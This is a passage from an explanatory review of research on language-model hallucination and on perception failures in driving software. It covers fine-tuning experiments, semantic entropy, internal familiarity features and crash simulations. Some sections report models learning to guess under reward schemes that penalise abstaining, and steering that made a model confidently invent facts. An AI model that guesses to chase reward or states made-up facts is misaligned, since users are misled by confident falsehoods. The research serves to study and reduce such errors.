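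The researchers put each question to the model in ten prompts, each containing four randomly chosen worked examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They called a fact "unknown" if none of the 170 answers was right (36% of questions), "highly known" if the most probable answer was right in every prompt (24%), "maybe known" if it was right in some but not all prompts (23%), and "weakly known" if only random samples were right (17%).

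Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when a copy had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples before training made almost no difference to accuracy at this peak. After 50 passes the copies had learned all the examples, and those trained on more unknown facts did worse on the test questions.

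A simple formula fits the results well, accounting for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole fine-tuning set. Suppose half the set is known and half unknown. A model that has learned all the known half and a tenth of the unknown half has k = 0.5 and u = 0.05, so the formula gives an accuracy of 40.1%. If training continues until the model has learned the whole set, u rises to 0.5 and accuracy falls to 36.4%.

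The model also got worse at answering seven kinds of question that were absent from the fine-tuning set, though the drop was less than half as large. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at naming the founders of companies.

In the most extreme version, the fine-tuning data contained only unknown facts. Accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. On highly known test questions, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The original model's most probable answer to these questions had been right in all ten prompts, so the questions were familiar. The unfamiliar material that caused the new errors was in the fine-tuning data, not the input. A more familiar question would not have prevented these errors, so they are not OOD errors.

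Training on the "maybe known" facts gave an accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for training only on the best-known facts. This is apparently because the model also benefits from practice on facts it recalls unreliably.

Gekhman and colleagues used one model and short answers in their experiment, and treated test accuracy as a measure of hallucination. They cite a separate experiment with multiple-choice questions that had similar results, and report that Meta's developers matched fine-tuning examples to the model's existing knowledge when they trained Llama 3.

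Gekhman and colleagues think such examples teach the model a general habit of answering without a basis. But *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which the names in newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. If this effect is the main cause of hallucinations, many of the wrong answers should be names from the fine-tuning set, whereas a general habit of guessing would produce a wider range of errors. The 2025 paper also notes that earlier experiments mostly mixed several types of knowledge in training, which makes the two explanations harder to tell apart.

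### What a model falls back on

Fine-tuning also affects which wrong answer a model gives. A model that cannot learn the right answer to each unfamiliar example can still reduce its training penalty by learning what the answers to such examples usually look like. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call the result an intelligent "blind guess". It is the single distribution of answers, P, that gives the lowest total penalty over all the unfamiliar examples:

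P_unf = argmin over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the target answer or reward for unfamiliar example i, and L is the penalty. In ordinary fine-tuning, P_unf is simply the mix of answers attached to the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would drift towards this mix as test questions became less familiar.

Researchers tested the prediction that a language model's answers to unfamiliar questions follow the pattern of answers to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. In the first copy's data, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second's, half were B and half were C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. On unfamiliar ones, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the four letters,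 while the second's approached an even split between B and C.

A second test used TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. A model fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model's fine-tuning data included "I don't know" equally often, but on randomly chosen questions. It also learned to abstain, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. The comparison is convincing because the two fine-tuning sets differed only in which questions had that answer.

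Kang and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers earn points and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. In one version, abstaining also lost 3 points, and in the other it cost nothing. A random guess among four options has an expected score of

¼ × 2 − ¾ × 3 = −1.75

which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the first model increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained, as the arithmetic predicts. Under the second scheme, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

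This experiment provides some of the missing evidence for the argument that right-or-wrong grading encourages hallucination. It shows that a model can learn to guess if abstaining earns the same reward as a wrong answer during training, but it doesn't show whether the developers of released models use such rewards.

Reinforcement learning often relies on a reward model, a second model that scores the answers. Unfamiliar examples in the reward model's training set shape its errors too. If all the unfamiliar answers in that set were correct, the reward model learned to rate unfamiliar answers as correct, including false ones. Kang and colleagues used reward model scores to train a language model to write biographies and plot summaries, and found that overestimates did more harm than underestimates.

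These experiments are about what the base model can answer. Kang and colleagues deliberately drew test questions from the same source as the fine-tuning questions, so the questions were familiar in form but asked about unfamiliar facts. They expect inputs unlike the fine-tuning data to produce nonsense instead of plausible falsehoods. Anyone who says a chatbot's input was out of distribution therefore has to specify which stage of training they mean.

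### Internal signals of familiarity

If a model guesses when a subject is unfamiliar, its internal calculations should differ between familiar and unfamiliar subjects. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a difference in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers x, which every layer updates. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates this list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

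x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, the d's are the directions, and nearly all the a's are zero for any one input. Researchers can often work out what a direction represents by looking at the text that makes its coefficient positive.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. For each direction, they calculated the difference between how often it was active on known names and on unknown ones. Some directions were active almost exclusively on one group, across all four kinds of name. In the smaller Gemma model, the directions that best separated the two groups were around the ninth layer. The "known" direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" direction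 on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Names that a model cannot describe might still have appeared in its training data, so Ferrando and colleagues also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" directions were active more often on these titles, and the "known" directions less often. A few titles may match older songs, but this check comes closer than the others to testing content that was absent from training.

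To find out whether the directions affect behaviour, they added a multiple of a direction to the model's internal numbers while it processed a question:

new x = x + αd

In the smaller Gemma chat model, adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made refusals slightly less common. In one example, it caused the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to answer a question about. A control experiment used ten random directions instead. The effects were weaker in the larger models. The added vectors were about twice as large as the model's usual internal values, so the experiment shows the directions' effects under strong intervention.

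They also traced part of the mechanism to attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of these heads retrieve facts about a name. The "unknown" direction made those heads attend less to the name, and the "known" direction made them attend more.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that makes the model decline to answer is on by default. When a question is about a well-known person such as Michael Jordan, features that represent known entities suppress this circuit and the model answers. The model declines a question about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, because the circuit stays on. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

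The suppression can also happen by mistake, when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The refusal circuit then switches off and the model makes up an answer. On this account, a partly familiar name can be more dangerous than a completely unfamiliar one, because the model would decline to answer about the unfamiliar name. Similarly, image detectors often miss new objects that resemble familiar ones. Anthropic demonstrates the mechanism in selected examples and does not estimate how many hallucinations this mechanism causes. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

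Both results count against a strong version of Cummings's claim that these models cannot assess their own estimates. A model may contain some information relevant to that assessment but not use it well. Ferrando and colleagues found a direction in an older Gemma chat model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones (AUROC 73.2%), but the model had answered those questions anyway.

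### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Most users cannot inspect a model's internal numbers, but they can ask it the same question several times. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this idea to develop a test for confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model sometimes names the target of a cancer drug correctly and sometimes gives a similar but wrong protein variant.

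The method has four steps:

1. Draw ten answers to the same question at random from the model's probabilities.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Estimate the probability pᵢ of each meaning. The standard method uses the probabilities the model gave to the answers in the group, and a simpler one uses the group's share of the ten answers.
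4. Calculate the semantic entropy, SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. Five answers give 1931, three give 1932 and two give 1936, in various wordings. With the simpler method,

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If all ten answers give the same year, they form one group with probability 1, and the entropy is 0. If all ten give different years, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

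Grouping by meaning matters because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. Ten different sentences that all name Paris as the capital of France would have an entropy of 2.30 if each wording counted as a separate answer, but their semantic entropy is 0.

Measuring the entropy of repeated answers suits the arbitrary facts in Kalai and Vempala's theorem. If a calibrated model is guessing a birthday, ten samples will all be different about 88% of the time, which gives the highest possible entropy for ten samples.

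Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 79%, compared with 69% for entropy over exact wordings and 70% for asking the model whether its own answer was true. A classifier trained to recognise wrong answers from the model's internal activations also reached 69%, and did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions. For the trained classifier, this supports Xu's objection that hallucination detectors must themselves generalise to new questions. Semantic entropy is less exposed to this problem because it needs no examples of hallucinations.

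For longer texts, they split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims about 21 people. They generated questions that each claim might answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. The entropy of these answers and the original claim, taken together, identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

Semantic entropy can raise false alarms when answers differ only in how much detail they give. Asked when a television company launched its digital service, one model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. These answers were compatible, but the method put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty.

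A more basic limitation is that the formula doesn't measure whether answers are true. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong. Suppose a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it with probability 95%. All ten samples will repeat it about 60% of the time. Exactly one will differ about 32% of the time, and the entropy is then only 0.33. The method would therefore treat the misconception as a confident answer in more than nine cases out of ten. Drawing more samples would measure the model's confidence more precisely but would not reveal the error.

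Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not meant to catch such errors or systematic failures of reasoning. They argue that these have different causes and that calling them all hallucinations is unhelpful. But their scores count every wrong answer, so the scores probably understate how well the method detects confabulations alone.

### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A model that repeats a misconception might have no better information. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked instead for cases where a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty even though it can give the right one.

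The researchers first selected questions for which a model's most probable answer and five random samples were all correct. They then asked the questions again after one of two introductions. In one, a child asks for help with a big school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, a student called Alice puts the questions to Bob, who is less clever and only needs to pass a test. Each prompt also included a worked example with a correct answer. The model now answered some of the questions incorrectly.

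Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. By these thresholds, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. The models included versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma did no better than the 9-billion-parameter one.

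Fine-tuning to follow instructions seemed to make the certainty scores less informative. About 20% of these errors had a first-token probability above 0.5 in the base version of Mistral, while about 20% had one above 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. This agrees with the theoretical point that later training can undo a base model's calibration.

Random noise is an unlikely explanation, because many errors recurred under both introductions. When the instruction-tuned Mistral answered trivia questions, 36% of the confident errors found under either introduction appeared under both. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by only 8%.

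The percentages are shares of the errors on questions that the model had shown it could answer, not of all hallucinations or all replies. Between 60% and 90% of these errors were on the uncertain side of the threshold. The story about Alice and Bob also gives a model a reason to produce wrong answers, because it assigns the model the role of a weak student. The child's request is better evidence because it assigns no such role.

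Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested in a follow-up, *HACK*, whether the models had the knowledge needed to answer correctly. They altered the models' internal numbers in a direction meant to favour true answers, which they reasoned could help only if the model had stored the correct fact. This removed up to 22% of the errors on questions a model had previously answered correctly, and less than 8% of those on questions it had consistently failed. The difference supports their classification, although 22% is a modest success rate. They again found that models were confident in some of the errors they made despite having the knowledge, from 9% to 43%. Models that knew the same fact often got it wrong under different conditions.

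These experiments are closer to the causal test for an OOD error than the experiments on missing facts are. Only the introduction changes, while the question and its right answer stay the same, so the new introduction caused the model's error. But nobody has shown that the introduction was unlike the training data, and requests for homework help are probably common on the web.

### What abstention costs

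The proofs leave open how many right answers abstention costs. Gekhman and colleagues measured this for one model. They fine-tuned it on a set in which half the facts were unknown, first with the true answers and then with "I don't know" in place of the unknown ones. The figures below are for the best stopping point, and the last three rows for the second model follow from the accuracy and the share answered that they report:

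| | True answers throughout | "I don't know" for unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100% | 58.7% |
| Right, as a share of all questions | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 57.0% | 38.2% |

The second model gave 34.6 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 6.7 fewer right ones, so it avoided about five errors for each right answer it lost. That would often be a good trade for a medical question, but a player in a pub quiz would prefer the first model. The new labels also prevented most of the damage from longer training. After 50 passes, the second model was still right in 61.8% of the answers it gave, while the first had fallen to 38.8%.

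### Why hallucination rates are hard to compare

The same results show how much a published rate depends on its definition. The second model hallucinated on 22% of all questions, or 38% of the questions it answered. A model that always declined to answer would have a rate of zero on the first measure and an undefined rate on the second. A useful report therefore gives the share of questions answered as well as the share of errors.

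The choice of questions can matter even more. When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a natural mix of facts, it correctly answered 98.0% of highly known test questions but only 1.8% of unknown ones. A tester could get almost any error rate from the same model by changing the proportions of the two types of question.

Researchers often choose hard questions. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages supplied with some of their question sets, because models made too few errors for a useful study when given the passages. For their biographies, they chose people notable enough for a Wikipedia page but without extensive biographies online. These are sensible ways to study hallucination, but the resulting rates do not estimate how often users encounter it.

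Measured hallucination rates also depend on scoring. A program that looks for an exact match may mark a correct synonym as a hallucination. Simhi and colleagues discarded between 10% and 45% of apparent hallucinations after checking for synonyms, alternative word forms and similar problems. Their filters were strict, so they probably discarded some real errors too.

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and many are small. Their error rates cannot be used as estimates for chatbots in 2026, which may also search the web before answering. Developers of newer models publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany a release, but those figures also depend on the questions, the scoring rules, access to search and how abstentions are reported. A comparison of two models is fair only if their tests match in all four respects.

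### Court filings and medical transcripts

Failures in use show that hallucinations have consequences, but reveal little about their rate or causes. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a New York federal court, lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six judicial decisions invented by ChatGPT. In 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Courts and opponents have reason to look up citations, so invented ones are more likely to be discovered than many other false statements. Even a complete count of such filings would not give a hallucination rate without the total number of filings that lawyers prepared with the same tools.

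The *Mata* case does not establish an OOD error either. Requests for precedents are ordinary, and legal opinions are common in web text. The model may have had no real decision to cite in support of the lawyers' argument, or it may have identified the legal topic and generated plausible case names. One could test whether unfamiliarity was the cause by asking the same model, in the same wording, for precedents on well-known and obscure points of law and comparing how many it invents for each.

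Speech-recognition models can also insert sentences that nobody spoke, which is a particular concern when doctors use them to record consultations. These errors are easier to verify than invented facts, because a listener can compare the transcript with the recording if someone has kept it. Long pauses are one suspected trigger. A researcher could test this by removing the pauses from a recording, leaving the speech unchanged, and transcribing it again. If the invented sentences disappeared, that would show the pauses caused them. To show that the pauses were also out of distribution, the researcher would need to know how common they were in the training audio.

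## Experiments on driving software with unfamiliar and false objects

Court records can show that a model's false answer did harm, but they seldom show why the model gave it. Experiments on driving software can provide better evidence of the cause of an error, because researchers choose the software's input and can repeat a scene with one thing changed. Some experiments test whether perception software detects an unfamiliar object. Others test what the car does when its perception is wrong or uncertain.

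### Marking strange objects pixel by pixel

Many perception systems use semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or sky. A network trained on Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes, typically has 19 classes and none for sheep, so it must assign a sheep's pixels to one of the wrong classes. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public benchmark for methods that try to mark objects outside the known classes as unknown.

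The benchmark has two tracks. The anomaly track contains 100 photographs from the web, with 26 kinds of object that fit none of the Cityscapes classes, such as animals and unusual vehicles. A car in a strange colour does not count, because it is still a car. The obstacle track contains 327 photographs of roads with objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on them, and methods are scored only on the road area. Chan and colleagues added this track partly because it can be unclear whether an object belongs to a class, such as whether a rickshaw is a car, while a driver needs to avoid anything solid on the road. They keep the correct labels private so that developers cannot tune their methods to them.

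A method gives each pixel an anomaly score. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that really belong to an anomaly, and average precision summarises it over all thresholds. The benchmark also reports the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when its threshold catches 95% of anomalous ones. The first results, in per cent, included these:

| Method | Anomalies: average precision | Anomalies: false alarms | Obstacles: average precision | Obstacles: false alarms |
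|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0 | 87.0 | 20.9 | 13.1 |
| Density of network features | 37.5 | 70.8 | 0.8 | 46.4 |
| Training on sample outliers | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 |

Methods designed for whole images did badly, and training on sample outliers helped enormously. The density method's performance collapsed on the obstacle track, which has many different road surfaces. Chan and colleagues explain that methods based on the statistics of Cityscapes do worse when the road surface changes. A density method can't distinguish asphalt that is unfamiliar but harmless from a real obstacle.

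Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, almost three-quarters of the flagged pixels are false alarms, because obstacles fill only 0.12% of the pixels in these photographs and clear road fills 39%. Catching 95% of the obstacle pixels means flagging 0.11% of the image correctly and 0.31% wrongly. The proportion of false alarms would be higher on real roads, because most stretches have no strange object on them.

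Pixel scores also give large objects more weight than small ones. Chan and colleagues therefore counted whole objects, and treated an object as found if its overlap score with the flagged area was above a threshold. At a threshold of one half, the best method missed 115 of 262 anomalies. It also flagged 421 regions that lay at least half outside any anomaly, about four per photograph. On the obstacle track, it missed 177 of 388 objects.

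Scores are much higher now. *LARAD* (2026) reports an average precision of 96.6% on the anomaly track, with 2.5% false alarms. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) scored 6.4 points higher than an earlier method on the same track by relating image features to text. In *SAFe*, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) claim the best result so far on the obstacle track.

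SAFe flags inputs of low density. The same approach failed when Glow gave house numbers a higher likelihood than familiar photographs, but SAFe models the features of two large pretrained vision networks instead of raw pixels. It averages the scores over each object's outline, then sets the score to the minimum wherever a separate model recognises road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky. This last step removes false alarms, such as one for a drawing on the road, but it would also remove the alarm for a real obstacle that the separate model misclassified as road.

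Pretrained networks make the results harder to interpret. Sheep are not among the 19 Cityscapes classes, but the vast image collection used for pretraining probably includes many of them. The benchmark then measures whether a system can recognise that an object is outside those classes, which is useful but easier than recognising an object that appeared in none of the system's training data.

An engineer who picked a detector from one leaderboard could easily pick the wrong one for another road, as results on Fishyscapes, an older benchmark, show. One part of Fishyscapes consists of street scenes with foreign objects pasted in, and another uses real photographs of objects left on German roads. LARAD's average precision is 98.0% on the pasted objects but 77.8% on the real ones, where an earlier method, PixOOD, reaches 93.6%. In 2021 the method that won both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks scored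 44.3% on the real Fishyscapes photographs, while a rival scored 64.9%.

SegmentMeIfYouCan also has 85 photographs taken at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms. Chan and colleagues left them out of their experiments because the conditions differed so much from the training data. That is understandable in a test of strange objects, but a driving system might have to handle a mattress on a motorway in a snowstorm. Chan and colleagues warn that the benchmark cannot be used to certify a system as fit for the road.

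### Confident boxes and rare scenes

Object detectors draw a box around each object instead of labelling every pixel. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) found in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* that detectors often assign objects from unknown classes to known ones with very high confidence, even though they were trained to reject anything outside the known classes. The box contains a real object, so this is not strictly a false detection. A car that labels a moose "pedestrian" may still brake for it, but the error matters more if the wrong label causes the car to mispredict how the animal will move.

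CODA, a 2022 dataset for testing whether detectors find unusual objects, contains 1,500 real driving scenes with about four such objects in each. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets reached a mean average recall of at most 12.8%. Recall is the share of objects that a detector finds, but this version averages over increasingly strict requirements for how closely the detector's box must fit the object, so the detectors did not necessarily miss the other 87% completely.

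A driving system must choose a path past a strange object as well as notice it. Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset (2025) tests that choice with 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours of driving in total. They show situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. The software receives a general route and images from eight cameras, and its score depends on how closely its path matches paths that human raters preferred. This is fairer than comparing its path with the one the recorded car took, since there may be several good ways round a fallen branch. But the recording does not react to the software, so the test cannot show whether a small early mistake would have led to a crash.

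Rare scenes may not be out-of-distribution (OOD) if a developer has trained the system on similar ones. A good score on such scenes shows that the system can handle rare situations, but not how it would handle situations nobody thought to collect data on.

### Five detectors approach a stop sign

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested five object detectors on a familiar object, a stop sign, under difficult conditions. The researchers, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, simulated a car approaching the sign at 30 miles per hour. They varied cloud, rain, fog and the position of the sun, and hid or altered the sign in different ways. The first set had 972 scenes, and the second had 1,056 harsher ones.

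Their test of safety compares recognition with stopping distance. For a speed of s km/h, a reaction time of r seconds and a friction coefficient f, the distance in metres is

s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

At 30 mph with a reaction time of one second, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). A detection that is early enough on a dry road can therefore be too late in rain, even if the rain doesn't affect the detectors. Vassilev and colleagues required the average confidence of the five detectors to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres, the dry-road stopping distance in their simulations, and not to fall below 0.75 after that.

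Among the weather conditions, fog and a low sun reduced performance the most. One failure happened in clear weather, when a parked ambulance partly covered the sign. Average confidence was near zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only when the car was less than 14 metres away. In another clear scene, where the sign's colour, contrast and texture had been changed, confidence fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car got closer, and later rose and fell again.

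The researchers also had a human drive a real car towards a sign with a person standing in front of it. At 10 mph, confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, dropped sharply to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered just before the stopping distance. At 25 mph, confidence stayed at about zero from 39 metres until the stopping distance of 19 metres, and reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres.

In the faster run, none of the five detectors reported a sign, so a monitor that treats disagreement between models as a warning would not have raised an alarm. If two of five detectors report a sign with confidence 0.9 and three report nothing, the standard deviation of their answers is 0.44, and a monitor can raise an alarm. If all five report nothing, the standard deviation is 0, the same as on an empty road. Semantic entropy fails in the same way when a chatbot repeats one misconception in every sample.

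These results don't show that unfamiliar inputs caused the errors. The ambulance hid part of the sign, and fog removes detail from an image, so even a detector trained on thousands of such scenes might have failed. Retraining the detectors on foggy images would help separate the two explanations. If they then recognised the sign in time, unfamiliarity was at least part of the problem. Continued failure could mean that the camera captured too little detail.

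The detectors were also general-purpose models trained on everyday photographs, and they had no lidar, radar or map data. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator's weather is simplified and its images are not photorealistic. The two real runs gave the same kind of results as the simulations, but they are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

### A planner that ignored uncertainty

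A perception module's uncertainty estimates help only if the planner acts on them. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) found crashes in which the planner did not act on these estimates. They tested openpilot, Comma AI's open-source driver-assistance system, on a simulated motorway with five other vehicles. They varied the weather, the starting positions and the other drivers' behaviour across runs of at most ten seconds. They counted a run as a failure if the car came within 0.1 seconds of a collision.

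Failures were rare, which makes them expensive to study by random sampling. To estimate a probability p to within a relative error ε takes roughly

(1 − p) / (p × ε²)

runs. For a failure rate of one in 10,000 and a relative error of 10%, that is about a million. Norden and colleagues instead split the rare event into a chain of more common ones. If f measures how close a run came to safety's limit, and the levels L₁ > L₂ > … fall towards the failure threshold γ, then

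P(f < γ) = P(f < L₁) × P(f < L₂ | f < L₁) × … × P(f < γ | f < L_{K−1})

A probability of one in 10,000 could be broken into four steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step the program keeps the most dangerous runs, makes varied copies of them, and looks for even more dangerous ones. The researchers then trained a generative model on the failures to find more of them. It needed about a hundredth as many simulations as random sampling to reach the same precision.

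The estimated failure rate was about one in 10,000 runs, or one per 1,250 miles. Most failures fell into four groups, each combining rain or direct sunlight on the camera with a high or low speed difference between vehicles. Failures were about twice as likely to involve rain as sunlight.

In one sunlight crash, the software at first located the car ahead with low uncertainty. When the sun then blinded the camera, the perception module correctly assigned high uncertainty to the other car's position, but its best estimate of that position also moved forward. The planner relied on that estimate without allowing enough for the uncertainty, and accelerated into the car.

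For example, using invented numbers, suppose perception first estimates that the car ahead is 40 metres away, with a standard deviation of 2, and then 60 metres away, with a standard deviation of 15. A planner that uses only the best estimates calculates that the gap has grown by 20 metres, and speeds up. Given the same information, a planner that subtracts two standard deviations from each estimate calculates that the gap has shrunk from 36 metres to 30, and slows down.

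A planner that brakes at every uncertain reading will brake for many hazards that do not exist. Norden and colleagues still recommend a more conservative response, and point out that testing either module alone would not have found this failure.

The crash is a poor example of an out-of-distribution error because the glare exposed a limit of the sensor. The module's warning was correct, which counts against Cummings's claim that driving models cannot assess the reliability of their own estimates, at least in this case. The weakness was in how the planner used the estimate.

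The 2019 failure rate is not a reliable estimate for current versions of openpilot or for cars on real roads. The simulation left out radar, which most cars with openpilot used at the time, and the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Openpilot's vision networks also received computer-generated images, so the test introduced a distribution shift. The low uncertainty before the glare suggests that the software could read those images reasonably well, but some of the other failures may depend on the rendering.

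### What distorted perception does to a car

Researchers can also feed errors directly to the planner without modelling why perception fails. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026), a journal paper first posted in 2025, reports 18,356 simulated crossings of one junction without traffic lights, 8,695 as a baseline and 9,661 with the injection software switched on. The paper uses "hallucination" for any distortion of what the planner receives, including missed objects and late information as well as false detections.

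The simulated car starts 250 metres from a one-way street on which five vehicles have right of way, travelling at up to 54 km/h. Simple control software predicts when each vehicle will occupy the junction, looks for a gap and adjusts the car's speed to reach it. Even in the baseline, the perceived positions contain some sensor error. The six distortions work as follows:

- Missed detection removes one of the first three crossing vehicles.
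- A blind region hides everything within an angle of 40, 50 or 60 degrees on the left, where the traffic comes from.
- Angular drift rotates the perceived positions by 5 to 25 degrees, to the left or right.
- A phantom adds a vehicle that does not exist.
- Latency delays the information by about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds.
- Linear drift multiplies each vehicle's distance from the junction by 1 + u, where u is a random number between −1 and 1 that stays fixed for the run.

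Nascimento and colleagues compared the odds of a collision, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a collision. An odds ratio of 2 means a distortion doubled the odds. The last column shows how much, on average, each distortion reduced the smallest distance between the car and the crossing traffic from its baseline of 8.62 metres.

| Distortion | Odds ratio for a collision | 95% confidence interval | Reduction in smallest distance |
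|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 | 1.85 m |
| Angular drift | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 | 1.72 m |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 | 1.60 m |
| Latency | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 | 1.11 m |
| Linear drift | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 | 1.52 m |

Linear drift was the only type without a statistically significant effect on collisions, but its interval is wide, so the experiment doesn't show that it is harmless. Seeing a false vehicle more than doubled the odds of a collision. Losing a real one was even more dangerous, as one would expect at a junction where the safe response to doubt is to wait.

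The probability of injection mattered more than the type. At 1% and 5%, the odds of a collision did not differ significantly from the baseline. They were 2.36 times the baseline odds at 10%, 3.47 times at 25% and 8.53 times (interval 6.73 to 10.86) at 50%. The published regression results imply that the car collided in about 1.3% of baseline runs and about 10% of runs at the 50% injection probability.

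In half of the conditions, these percentages were the probability that the distortion appeared in any one control cycle. There were about 69 cycles a second, so a 50% probability made the distortion flicker on and off. In the other half, they were the probability that the distortion lasted for the whole run, and the remaining runs had no distortion. The odds ratio was 2.34 for the flickering distortions and 3.86 for the lasting ones. The second figure understates the effect of a lasting distortion, because the five probabilities average 18%, so about four in five of those runs should have had no distortion. If the undistorted runs had the baseline collision rate, the car collided in roughly one in five of the distorted runs.

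The same arithmetic casts doubt on the distance results. The smallest distance fell by an average of 1.73 metres across all the runs in the lasting condition. If only 18% of those runs contained a distortion, and the others matched the baseline, the distance in the distorted runs must have fallen by about 9.5 metres, which is impossible because the baseline distance was 8.62 metres. Something else probably differed between these runs and the baseline runs. The reduction was also almost as large at a probability of 1% as at 50%. The collision results seem more reliable, because the runs at 1% and 5% serve as a second control and show no increase in collisions.

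Effects also differed widely within the same type of error, which the averages do not show. A rotation of 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but one of 0.29 seconds did not raise them significantly. Hiding or inventing the first crossing vehicle raised the odds about sixfold, whereas doing the same to the third cut them to about a quarter. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such patterns mainly to the layout and timing of this junction, and say that the size of the effects applies only to the scenario and software they tested.

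The control software was deliberately simple. A commercial system that tracks objects over time might ignore a vehicle that vanishes for a hundredth of a second, and so handle the flickering distortions better. More importantly, the researchers chose how often each distortion occurred. The experiment shows that distorted perception can cause collisions and that some distortions were worse than others in this setup. It does not estimate how often they occur in real cars, or how many of them come from unfamiliar inputs rather than a loose sensor or an overloaded processor.

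### Answers about a road the model cannot see

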